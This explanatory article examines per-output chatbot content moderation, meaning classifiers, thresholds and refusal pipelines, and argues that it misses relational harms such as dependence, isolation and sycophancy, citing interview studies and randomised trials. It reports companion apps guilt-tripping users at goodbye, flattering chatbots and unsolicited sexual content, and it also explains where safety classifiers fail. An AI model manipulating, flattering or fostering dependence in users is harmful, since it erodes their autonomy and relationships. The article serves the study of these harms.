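# Per-output content moderation and relational harms from conversational AI

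## How chatbots are checked one reply at a time

Per-output content moderation decides what a chatbot may say by checking each reply on its own against a list of forbidden content. Companies use it to stop systems such as ChatGPT from explaining how to build a weapon or encouraging suicide. Relational harm arises from the pattern of a person's ongoing relationship with a chatbot and need not be present in any single reply. Over weeks of messages that each look harmless, a user may come to depend on the chatbot for comfort or sink deeper into a delusion that it keeps agreeing with. Several of the rules that legislators have written for chatbots also judge replies one at a time, and critics argue that this approach misses relational harm.

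### Turns, sessions and stored memory

A conversational AI system, or chatbot, answers messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to predict the next words and that its maker has then trained to act as an assistant. A turn is one message and the reply to it, and a session is a series of turns in one chat. At every turn, the software sends the model the earlier turns along with the new message, so the chatbot can refer to a remark from an hour ago. When the user opens a new chat, the model has none of this history unless the product has stored memory, which consists of notes on the user or passages from old chats that the software saves and inserts into later sessions. Much of the sense of talking to someone who has known the user for months therefore comes from a feature that the company chose to build and could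 switch off.

*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) defines companion chatbots as agents designed for sustained social interaction, usually with a persistent persona. The characters on companion products such as Replika, Nomi, Chai and Character.AI express affection and remember personal details, and some send messages unprompted. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini have come to fill the same role. They write in the first person, and people often start using them for a practical task and only later rely on them for company. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, estimated that 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations that suggest heightened emotional attachment, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. With the roughly 800 million users that Fraser and colleagues cite, that is about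 1.2 million people.

It is harder to say what a good reply is when one assistant has several roles. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, tested Anthropic's assistant, Claude, on sensitive topics that teenagers raise. It concluded that a multi-use assistant cannot reliably judge when to inform, when to listen and when to send the person to someone else.

### From written policy to blocked reply

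A moderation pipeline begins with a written policy that lists what the system must not produce. OpenAI offers outside developers a free moderation model, and its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the model's thirteen categories. They cover harassment, hate, advice on illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence, with subdivisions such as instructions for self-harm. None concerns dependence, isolation or flattery.

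Next comes a classifier, a model that reads a piece of text and scores how likely it is to break the policy. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the calculation in general form. Let C be the content, P the policy and I the instruction to the classifier, and let y = 1 mean that the content violates the policy. The system flags the content if

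Pr(y = 1 | I, P, C) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1 that engineers set by trying the classifier on examples with known answers. A low threshold catches more harmful text and also stops more harmless text. ShieldGemma, a classifier from Google, applies the formula almost literally. As *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes, it compares the model's probabilities for the words "Yes" and "No" when asked whether a text violates a policy, and cuts at 0.5.

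A reply that scores 0.4 passes that cut-off. If the next five hundred replies to the same person also score 0.4, they all pass too, because the formula doesn't account for earlier messages unless someone includes them in C. Designers vary what goes into C. The instructions for Nvidia's classifier in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) call for separate labels on the user's request and the model's response. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that reads a conversation and then scores the risk of the assistant's message alone. The score can therefore take context into account even when the verdict applies to a single reply. Some newer tools can also classify a whole chat.

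How well this works depends on the category. OpenAI reports its free model's accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects both how much harmful text a classifier catches and how often its flags are correct, with 1 being perfect. The model scored 0.950 on sexual content, 0.673 on instructions for self-harm and 0.637 on threatening harassment. The list of categories matters at least as much as the accuracy. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) reports a test of three classifiers on 154 high-quality and 104 low-quality therapy conversations. OpenAI's model flagged 2% of the annotated items and ShieldGemma flagged 1%. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%, but about nine in ten of its flags were for "Specialized Advice", a category that covers much of what any therapist does. Poor therapy is not always dangerous, so a low flag rate does not prove that a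 classifier failed. But two-fifths of the conversations were low-quality, so a classifier that flagged only 1 or 2% cannot have flagged most of them. The classifiers judged entire transcripts, but more text does not help a classifier find something that its list leaves out.

A flag then triggers an action. The simplest is a refusal, in which the software withholds the reply or the model declines. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as unsafe and refers suicidal users to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. If a user appears to be planning to hurt someone else, OpenAI sends the chat to human reviewers, who can ban the account or, if the threat is imminent, notify the police. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a classifier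 that runs over active conversations and brings up a banner with helplines when it detects suicidal thoughts. The system can also rewrite a reply as a partial or more general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail.

Companies also train the model to produce fewer bad replies, so that fewer reach the filter. This training also judges one reply at a time. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the paper behind OpenAI's current method, calls the approach "output-centric". Earlier training taught models to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. The newer method scores the model's answers during training, lowering the reward for unsafe ones in proportion to their severity and raising it for helpful ones.

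Checks on individual replies can treat emotional dependence, which means reliance on a chatbot that the user finds hard to reduce and that impairs other parts of life, as one more type of forbidden reply. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists "emotional reliance" among its tests for disallowed content, next to hate and extremism. The model's score on difficult test prompts improved from 0.507 for the August 2025 version to 0.976 for the October version. The test does not measure whether any user became less dependent.

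By 2026 some checks looked beyond the single reply. The main safety measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is still the share of responses and actions that its policies do not disallow, but the card also reports tests on self-harm and violence in which the danger typically cannot be recognized from any single message. Earlier, in May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one chat into another. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only where it sees a risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. They do not cover dependence or slow withdrawal from other people.

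### A method from social media

Checking text one item at a time predates these chatbots. According to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), early filters for language models were ordinary content moderation tools such as Google's Perspective API. Their makers had not designed them for long exchanges. The tests that OpenAI reports for its own moderation model reflect the same origin, since they include tweets, Reddit comments and posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

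Item-by-item review makes sense for posts because each one is self-contained, other people can see and report it, and taking it down stops it from spreading further. A chatbot's reply has no audience beyond the user, and deleting it after the user has read it achieves little. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*, point out that social media moderation deals mainly with what users post, whereas disputes over chatbots concern what the company's own system tells the user. They add that legal experts largely expect Section 230, the American statute that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, not to protect chatbots in the same way.

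Chatbot companies adopted much of the moderation system used on social media. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes blocklists, user reports, human review, warnings, account restrictions and appeals, all familiar from Facebook or YouTube. The written rules for chatbots are shorter. Carozza and Nossel, who sit on the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, count about 80 pages of community standards for Meta's social networks and just over three pages of use policy for its AI.

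In 2021, TikTok said it was testing ways to avoid recommending runs of similar videos, such as those on extreme dieting or sadness, that might be fine individually but harmful in clusters. *Addressing Cumulative Online Harms Through Human Rights Law* (Baghdasaryan, 2025) cites this as a sign that social media platforms had started to see risk in repetition as well as in content.

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that regulators and academics wrongly picture moderation as a court, where moderators apply rules to one post after another and users who lose can appeal. Scale is one reason this picture is wrong. Douek guessed in an interview with Justin Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show* that Facebook had made some 300,000 removal decisions since the conversation began. No institution gets all of those right, so someone has to choose which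 errors to prefer. Douek's *Governing Online Speech* (2021) gives the example of Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical masks in March 2020. Its automated enforcement also affected volunteers sewing masks by hand. Looser enforcement would have spared the volunteers but let through more of the profiteers.

Two other points in the interview apply more directly to chatbots. First, Douek says the most important decisions are about which features users get and what the software amplifies, and platforms make these before anyone posts anything. Second, some wrongdoing can't be detected by looking at individual posts. Much of the material in Russia's influence campaign around the 2016 American election was unobjectionable, including a Bernie Sanders colouring book; the problem was how the accounts worked together. A right of appeal addresses neither issue, so Douek calls the usual remedies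 "accountability theatre" and wants regulators to examine a platform's systems in advance.

Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replied that the scholars being criticized had never held the courtroom view and had described moderation as a system for years. Klonick also objected that individual decisions are part of any such system, and that playing them down puts hard-won procedural rights at risk. The first objection is about credit, but the second matters in practice because nobody can estimate an error rate without examining individual cases.

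Douek was writing about platforms, so the argument needs some adjustment for chatbots. Douek has in mind a system that aggregates decisions across millions of users, but relational harm builds up over many replies to one user. A company could publish excellent error rates for its classifier over all the replies it generates in a year, and satisfy much of what a systems regulator would ask, without knowing how three thousand of those replies affected one lonely person. Douek's attention to upstream choices carries over most easily, and for a chatbot those choices include memory, persona and unprompted messages.

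### Why the method is attractive

One advantage of per-output moderation is speed. A small classifier can check a reply before it reaches the screen, so the company can prevent the harm. Content that is dangerous on a single reading, such as a description of a suicide method, requires a check this fast. Models trained on the same principle of judging one reply at a time handle clear cases well. Anthropic reports that its late-2025 models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of single messages that showed clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer test conversations, the figures were 86% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 78% for Sonnet 4.5, but these scenarios also varied in urgency and tested more skills, so length alone may not explain the gap.

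Checking replies one at a time is also cheap, and developers can use OpenAI's moderation model for free. More careful checking takes more computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a two-stage process. Fast classifiers pick out text on risky subjects, and a slower reasoning model then checks that text against a policy. In some launches, this kind of safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

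Outsiders can, in principle, audit the method. Anyone with the policy and a set of labelled replies can run the classifier, count its mistakes and repeat the test after an update. The reasoning models also give written reasons for each verdict. The threshold is harder to audit, because, as *Policy Over Purpose* notes, a system's categories may be public while the score at which a reply counts as a violation is not.

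Checking replies one at a time also has a privacy advantage. The classifier needs only the reply and perhaps a few lines around it. To notice that someone has grown more isolated over several months, a company would have to keep and analyse records of that person's state of mind from some of their most private conversations.

Finally, a list of forbidden content gives firms and courts a clear rule. Engineers can test a product against it before release, and judges can compare transcripts with it afterwards. "Do not encourage self-harm" is easier to apply than "do not foster an unhealthy relationship", and the vaguer rule could lead companies to interfere with people whose chatbot use does them no harm. Fraser and colleagues stress that emotional engagement with a chatbot is not inherently pathological. Like Carozza and Nossel, they regard content rules as necessary but insufficient.

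Four bodies of law now apply to these products, and they differ in how much they focus on individual replies. The EU AI Act prohibits certain manipulative systems and requires that users know when they are dealing with a machine. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms and search engines, provides for appeals over individual items and requires the largest services to assess the risks of their service as a whole. State chatbot laws in the United States, including those in New York and California, require operators to respond to signs of suicidal intent and to remind users that the chatbot is not human. Product liability law lets injured people and bereaved families argue in court that a chatbot's design was defective, regardless of what any one reply contained.

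## What counts as a relational harm

Whether any of those laws covers relational harm depends on what the term means. Under the definition given earlier, a relational harm occurs when the pattern of a relationship leaves someone worse off. A harm can meet this definition even if some of the replies are harmful on their own. For example, an AI companion that slowly isolates its user may also make a cruel remark. A filter may catch that remark, but the user would have become isolated even if the companion had never made it.

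Researchers define relational harm differently. Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, define it as sustained interaction undermining the user's psychological wellbeing or emotional autonomy, which is close to the definition above. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, count any adverse outcome that arises within or through the relationship, so anger at one clumsy reply can qualify. They exclude problems that began elsewhere and that the user only tells the chatbot about. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, focus on damage to the conditions for reciprocal human relationships, and some of this harm falls on partners and friends who never use the chatbot. The definition above can include those partners and friends because it refers to "harm to a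 person", though most of the evidence concerns users. It excludes anger at a single reply unless the history of the relationship explains that anger.

### Boundaries with other harms

One way to tell relational harm from harmful content is to ask whether the reply would endanger a stranger who read it once. Instructions for suicide would, but "I missed you" would not. The same test identifies wrong information as harmful content, since an error such as a misstated drug dose is visible in the reply and a correction removes it. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) likewise say in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* that a reviewer can judge toxic language and factual errors from a single response.

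False information and relational harm can occur together. A chatbot makes a mistake if it agrees once with a user's false belief that the neighbours are spying on them. If it keeps agreeing for months, the user may become unwilling to believe anyone who says otherwise, and correcting the original statement will then do little to undo the harm.

A single act of manipulation is harder to separate from relational harm, because it often exploits an existing bond. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of popular companion apps, which commonly responded to a user's goodbye with guilt appeals or messages implying that the user couldn't leave without the chatbot's permission. A reviewer can recognise such a message without seeing the rest of the chat. But as Ibrahim and colleagues note, manipulative wording doesn't prove that the user's decision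 changed. Such a message becomes part of a relational harm if, for example, the app sends it every night and the user gradually gives up evenings with friends.

Ifländer and colleagues distinguish research on engagement, or how a system captures attention and lengthens sessions, from their own question of how it affects a person's emotional life. Compulsive use of an app is a behavioural problem that does not require a relationship with it, as when someone loses sleep over a puzzle game. A person who talks to an AI companion for only twenty minutes a day may still stop confiding in anyone else. Hours of use are therefore a poor measure of relational harm, although the two often occur together.

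### Three kinds of accumulation

Small harms can add up. Ifländer and colleagues cite a recommendation system that showed a teenager more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content before the teenager's suicide. This harm was cumulative but not relational, because the system did not converse with the teenager. The harm from an AI companion that belittles its user a little every day adds up in the same way. A filter with a low enough threshold could in principle catch these small harms, but it would also block harmless text.

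Harm can also come from a gradual change in the user, so that the same reply has a different effect in March than it had in January. Picano and Niyato model this with five stages. The user begins with practical tasks, then attributes thoughts and feelings to the system, then adapts their own behaviour to its apparent social role. After that, emotional attachment extends into daily life, and finally the chatbot displaces human relationships. The probability that the relationship moves to stage z′ at the next turn is

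P(z′ | z, a, x)

where z is the current stage, a is the type of reply (one that reinforces companionship, for example, or one that keeps a boundary) and x is the user's profile. Harm means reaching a stage at or above a chosen threshold. In this model a reply has no fixed harm score, because its effect depends on where the user already stands. Picano and Niyato tested their method in simulation and say that it still needs checking against long-term data from real users, so the stages are an assumption about how people change.

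In the remaining kind, the harm exists only in the sequence. Suppose an AI companion replies warmly whenever the user cancels plans with friends and flatly whenever the user goes out. Each reply is fine on its own, and adding up scores for the individual replies wouldn't reveal the harm either, since a good friend might be just as warm and just as flat overall. The user learns to stay at home because the tone of each reply depends on what they did, and they wouldn't learn this if the same replies came in a shuffled order.

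Ibrahim and colleagues use two related terms for a chatbot's behaviour. It is "compositional" when each response looks benign but repetition produces the effect, and "emergent" when it appears only after several turns. Emergent behaviour may be visible in the reply where it appears, so a filter that checks every live reply could catch it, but a laboratory test that stops after the first reply would miss it.

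### What long-term users report

Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, asked users what had gone wrong. They recruited 20 adults through eight Reddit communities devoted to AI companionship and interviewed them by Zoom, phone or Discord in November 2025. The participants had used companions for between four months and five years, on dedicated products such as Replika and Kindroid and on general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Two researchers coded the transcripts. They treated what participants said about their own lives as authoritative and did not try to verify it.

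The study sorts bad experiences into three levels. Negative affect is the irritation that any product can cause, such as through a clumsy interface, and is not harm. Risk of harm covers conditions that may, over time, hurt someone or damage the user's other relationships, such as deepening dependency or a weakening grip on reality. Realised harm has already happened, such as a user's distress after a platform removes a companion.

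Emotional dependence and flattery appeared mainly as risks, while the most pervasive realised harm was unsolicited sexual or violent content. One participant deleted a Nomi companion that kept producing fetish material, and another had lasting nightmares after companions brought up sexual violence without warning. A better filter on individual replies might have stopped much of this content. Other realised harms came from the safety systems. When OpenAI's system intervened in one conversation, the tone changed and a badge appeared, and the participant felt "stigmatized just for having a feeling".

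Most of the effort to limit harm came from participants. They reminded themselves that they were addressing a program, chose carefully whom to tell about their companions, and resigned themselves to losing privacy. One who had posted about a companion online received death threats. Complaints to companies achieved little. A Replika moderator answered one participant in legal language and hinted that the participant had tried to break the safeguards. Eom and colleagues conclude that those with less control bear more of the responsibility. The company decides what the companion remembers and how long it exists, and the user copes with the results. Participants continued despite knowing the risks. One who felt emotionally dependent on ChatGPT said, "I am not blind. I see that I am."

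That last finding is less surprising because the researchers recruited from forums for companion users, which attract people who kept using their companions. People who quit altogether or came to severe harm are probably under-represented. The participants were mostly English-speaking and Western, and each gave one account from memory. Twenty interviews can show that such experiences occur and how users explain them, but not how common the experiences are or whether a platform's design caused them.

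### Attachment and dependence

Several participants resented outsiders who treated companionship as an illness. One was uncomfortable being taken for a sick person who had to be "somehow rescued". Eom and colleagues give this complaint a theoretical basis, arguing that reliance is part of what makes any intimate relationship matter, so relying on a companion cannot by itself be a symptom. The label also causes harm, because participants who feared it told other people less about their companions and so lost outside opinions that might have helped them judge the relationship.

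Nguyen and colleagues accept much of this. They don't consider attachment, intimacy or affection towards an AI a problem in itself, and they count reliance as overreliance only when it becomes compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy. But the signs they look for include sharing one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which are also part of ordinary friendship. This may partly explain why they found such signs in 63.2% of conversations but observable harm in only 10.5%.

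Emotional dependence is defined by both difficulty in cutting down and impairment elsewhere in life, and both are needed to tell it from attachment. A widower who talks to a companion every evening and would hate to stop, but who sleeps, works and sees his daughter as before, is attached. A student who has tried to cut down, failed, and stopped going to classes is dependent. Neither strong feeling nor grief at a loss distinguishes the two, and exclusivity is a weak sign of dependence in people who had nobody to begin with. It helps to ask what the user wants on reflection. Knox and colleagues use the comparison of a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit. A companion can likewise give a user what they want tonight while working against what they want in the longer term.

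Some users call themselves dependent, and the objection that "dependence" medicalises attachment doesn't answer their case, though it is right about most attachment. One interview participant, a self-described advocate for AI, urged the researchers to name addiction explicitly as a harm. Ifländer and colleagues also count effects that the person doesn't recognise as harmful, arguing that a system can change the feelings by which someone would notice a loss. This surely happens sometimes, but without an outward sign such as lost sleep or lost friends, an observer could treat a user's contentment as evidence of damage, and the user would have no way to prove otherwise.

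### Hard cases

Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, imagines an AI companion that remembers that a child was lonely yesterday. It tells the child that it missed them, promises always to be there, and encourages them to come back when they feel misunderstood. A caring relative could say the same things, and at this point the child is at risk but has not been harmed. If the child starts turning down invitations because the companion is easier company, and loses friends as a result, the risk has become a relational harm, even though the companion's replies have not changed.

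Lawmakers can have good reason to act before that point, but they then need to say which risks are serious enough to justify this. The European Commission's KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would act early on features likely to create emotional dependence in minors. Roeingh describes the grey area as cases where the chatbot acts upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or pulls the child away from other people. Roeingh adds that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

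An isolated adult may be better off with an AI companion than with nobody. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, cite causal evidence that companions reduce loneliness, and work in which Replika users reported fewer suicidal thoughts. Whether the companion can still harm such a person depends on what their situation is compared with. Knox and colleagues count a person as harmed if they are worse off than they would be either without the companion or with one its makers had designed more responsibly.

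The adult is better off with this companion than with none, but may be worse off than with a better one, for instance if this one's replies turn sullen whenever the adult mentions joining a club. The comparison with a better companion needs some restraint, because almost any product could be better, and Knox and colleagues say that failing to benefit someone is not harming them. A workable test is whether a particular feature left the adult worse off than the same companion would have without it. Under this test, the company can't use the companion's overall benefit to excuse the sullen replies, though those replies don't prove that the adult should have no companion.

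Withdrawing a companion can also cause harm. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play worldwide, and companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Users wrote about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the change, and 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day afterwards. There was no comparable shift in the same period of 2022 or after a later Replika update. Forum moderators posted links to suicide hotlines, and in March the company let users who had joined before February restore the old version.

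Posts show users' mood but not their clinical condition, and some of the anger may have been annoyance at losing a paid feature. A separate survey of 120 Replika users suggests that the anger wasn't only about the feature. Asked how much they would mourn various losses on a 100-point scale, users gave an average of 64 for their Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet.

According to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it on 13 February 2026. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the August protest, all written by only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or similar tasks.

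*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) compares this kind of grief to bereavement, except that it affects every user at once and other people seldom accept it as real. The paper also calls such endings unannounced, but OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice of one in February.

Some people draw the opposite lesson from the protests. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. Wu notes that OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Users' grief doesn't show whether their attachment was unhealthy, because people also grieve for relationships that were good for them. The distress still counts as relational harm because it comes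 from the user's history with the model, and the same update wouldn't upset a new user. Moderating individual replies can't prevent it, because there is no offending reply to block. But a company can change how it ends the product, and Knox and colleagues suggest insurance to keep servers running or a contractual duty to release the code.

A human friend could have the same effects as an AI companion. Friends also say "I missed you", and some friendships leave a person isolated, so the injury may be identical. Nguyen and colleagues drew part of their list of relational harms from research on human relationships. But friends get tired, disagree and have needs of their own, and Ifländer and colleagues argue that people who grow used to a partner without such friction may find human relationships harder to sustain. Unlike a friend, a companion is also a product, and the company behind it can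 set its manner, charge for access and alter millions of companions in one update.

### Chatbots as fictional characters

Novels can harm people too. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men, apparently because they identified with its hero. Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* that people engage with chatbots much as they do with characters in novels and video games. They build on the philosopher Kendall Walton's view that a work of fiction is a prop in a game of make-believe. A novel can move readers even though they know its hero does not exist. A chatbot's text is also a prop, but it adapts to the user, who helps write the story. One woman who had set up ChatGPT as her boyfriend said she did not believe he was real, "but the effects that he has on my life are real".

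On this view most attached users are not deluded, which supports the complaint about medicalising them. Voinea and colleagues still hold the companies responsible, even though readers usually answer for what they do after reading a novel. They argue that a creator is morally responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person could foresee and take steps to prevent. A chatbot company can foresee that some users will become attached, even if it can't predict which ones. Unlike Goethe, who could not watch his readers or alter the copies they had bought, it can also monitor conversations and change the product at any time. Companies also make the fiction "leaky". The chatbot refers to the user's real life, its messages arrive in a window like the one people use with friends, and the conversation has no set end.

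The argument about foresight and control is persuasive, but one of the proposed remedies fits the theory badly. Voinea and colleagues recommend reminding users that the chatbot is fictional, though they also say that most users already know this and feel attached anyway. Their proposal to limit memory and personalisation addresses the leakiness more directly. They also cite Replika's cut to erotic role-play as an example of how quickly a company can act to prevent harm. Replika's users mourned after that update, so a company with this much control is responsible for how it intervenes as well as for failing to intervene.

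## Evidence that effects build up with use

Users' accounts can show that a relationship with a chatbot went badly, but not that weeks of use caused this. To test that, researchers have to follow people over time and compare them with similar people who used a different chatbot, used one less, or stopped. Random assignment is the best way to make the groups similar. Many results below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people ordinarily differ on a scale. By convention, a difference of 0.2 SD is small and 0.8 SD is large.

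### Trials that assign people to weeks of use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether four weeks with it is better or worse than four weeks without it.

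An earlier account of the same trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), was more positive about voice, reporting that it was associated with better wellbeing after controlling for how long people used the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk after they had started using their assigned version, so this adjustment loses some of the protection of random assignment, and the revised result is safer to rely on.

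Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly the chatbot tried to befriend the user. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download, and trained a vector v that captures relationship-seeking behaviour, such as jokes, claimed feelings and signs of interest in the user. While the model writes, the software changes its internal state from h to

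h + λv

A positive λ makes the chatbot warmer, a negative λ makes it colder and more formal, and a λ of zero leaves its behavior unchanged. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

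Participants' enjoyment and attachment moved in different directions. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Yet people who used the warm versions reported an average of 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and more interest in future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", as it can in addiction. Sadness at parting also rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, slightly faster for the warm ones. Most of that rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may be due more to the approaching farewell than to steadily growing attachment.

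Accumulation is clearer when participants are compared by topic. In the first week, people who discussed emotional matters scored 7 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, and by the fourth week the gap was 10 points. The gap in willingness to share personal information grew from 4 points to 9. Both groups had the same schedule of sessions and neither chose its topic, so self-selection can't easily explain why the gaps widened. "Reliance" here includes wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and acting on its advice, and is much milder than emotional dependence.

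Kirk and colleagues found that a month of contact with a warm version of the model raised interest in future AI companionship by almost 6 points compared with a cold version, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. This is the pattern expected if the effect builds up with use. But the people in the month-long trial had also talked to the model much more recently when their interest was measured, and people were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

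None of this changed participants' mental health much. Warm and cold versions had the same effect on emotional health (a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing), and their effects on loneliness and social connection did not detectably differ. Participants who discussed emotional topics ended up with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those who discussed politics, but about the same as those who had only one conversation. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm.

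The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. In 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a signal that dependency is forming. This does not mean that 23% became dependent, because the label depends on the direction of two trends, one of which includes the sadness of the final week, and many people with cold versions also fit it. The difference between groups is more useful. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional.

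Attachment also depended on how warm the chatbot was. It peaked at a moderate setting, around λ = 0.5, and fell when the chatbot became effusive. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become steadily more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model scored about λ = 0.3, closer to the peak than to either extreme.

### Flattery and memory

A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic, that is, without agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested sycophancy separately in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The study had 1,364 participants, representative of the American population. For three weeks, three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that stayed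 neutral or one that challenged them. A fourth group had no AI conversations.

People who used the affirming chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD). They were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. Their experience of other people had changed, but they did not spend less time with them.

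The shift in where people wanted to go for advice appeared early and then persisted. Of the measures taken after each session, only the feeling of being understood by the chatbot kept rising. In another of the experiments, with 592 people, one conversation with the affirming chatbot made participants expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them. Testers could therefore detect part of the effect after a single chat if they asked about the user's other relationships as well as reading the replies. These comparisons are with a neutral chatbot, so they show the effect of flattery, not of chatbots in general. Many users may still choose the flattering chatbot. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the affirming one.

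Stored memory had less effect than its role in companion products would suggest. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the model access to earlier chats made people see it as slightly more of a friend but had no effect on mental health or on how much people liked it. In the flattery trial, participants felt increasingly understood even though the chatbot kept no record of earlier sessions. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with access to past sessions, one given users' survey answers and one given no information about them. The 992 participants sought relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Their sense of closeness to the chatbot changed more with repeated contact than with either kind of personalisation.

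A law that limited memory might therefore reduce attachment less than lawmakers hope. But a summary of four earlier sessions gives a companion much less to draw on than three years of shared history, and no trial here has tested a companion with that much history.

Researchers also test chatbots that are safer than some of the ones people use. In a pilot, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional tone of a conversation, so they rewrote its instructions before the main study. An ethics board would expect such a change, but it means the trial can't show how five days with the original version would have affected people.

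### What happens when people stop

Researchers can also measure the effect of long use by taking the chatbot away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid participants to give up AI assistants, one group for 14 days and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

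Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also met more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. Mood and broader wellbeing did not differ between the groups at either point.

Most participants were not companion users. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had started asking colleagues for ideas or relatives for recipes. If the chatbot made people lonelier by answering such questions, the harm would be cumulative but not relational, because it would not require a bond with the chatbot. No filter would detect this harm, because the recipe itself is harmless and the loss is a phone call that someone didn't make.

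The result needs some caution. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with only 74% of the one-day group, so Zhao and colleagues had to adjust statistically for the missing people. Participants knew whether they were abstaining, and everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, an offer that the people most attached to a chatbot might have refused. Even if the effect of 0.10 SD is real, it could be too small for most people to notice.

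### Evidence of benefit

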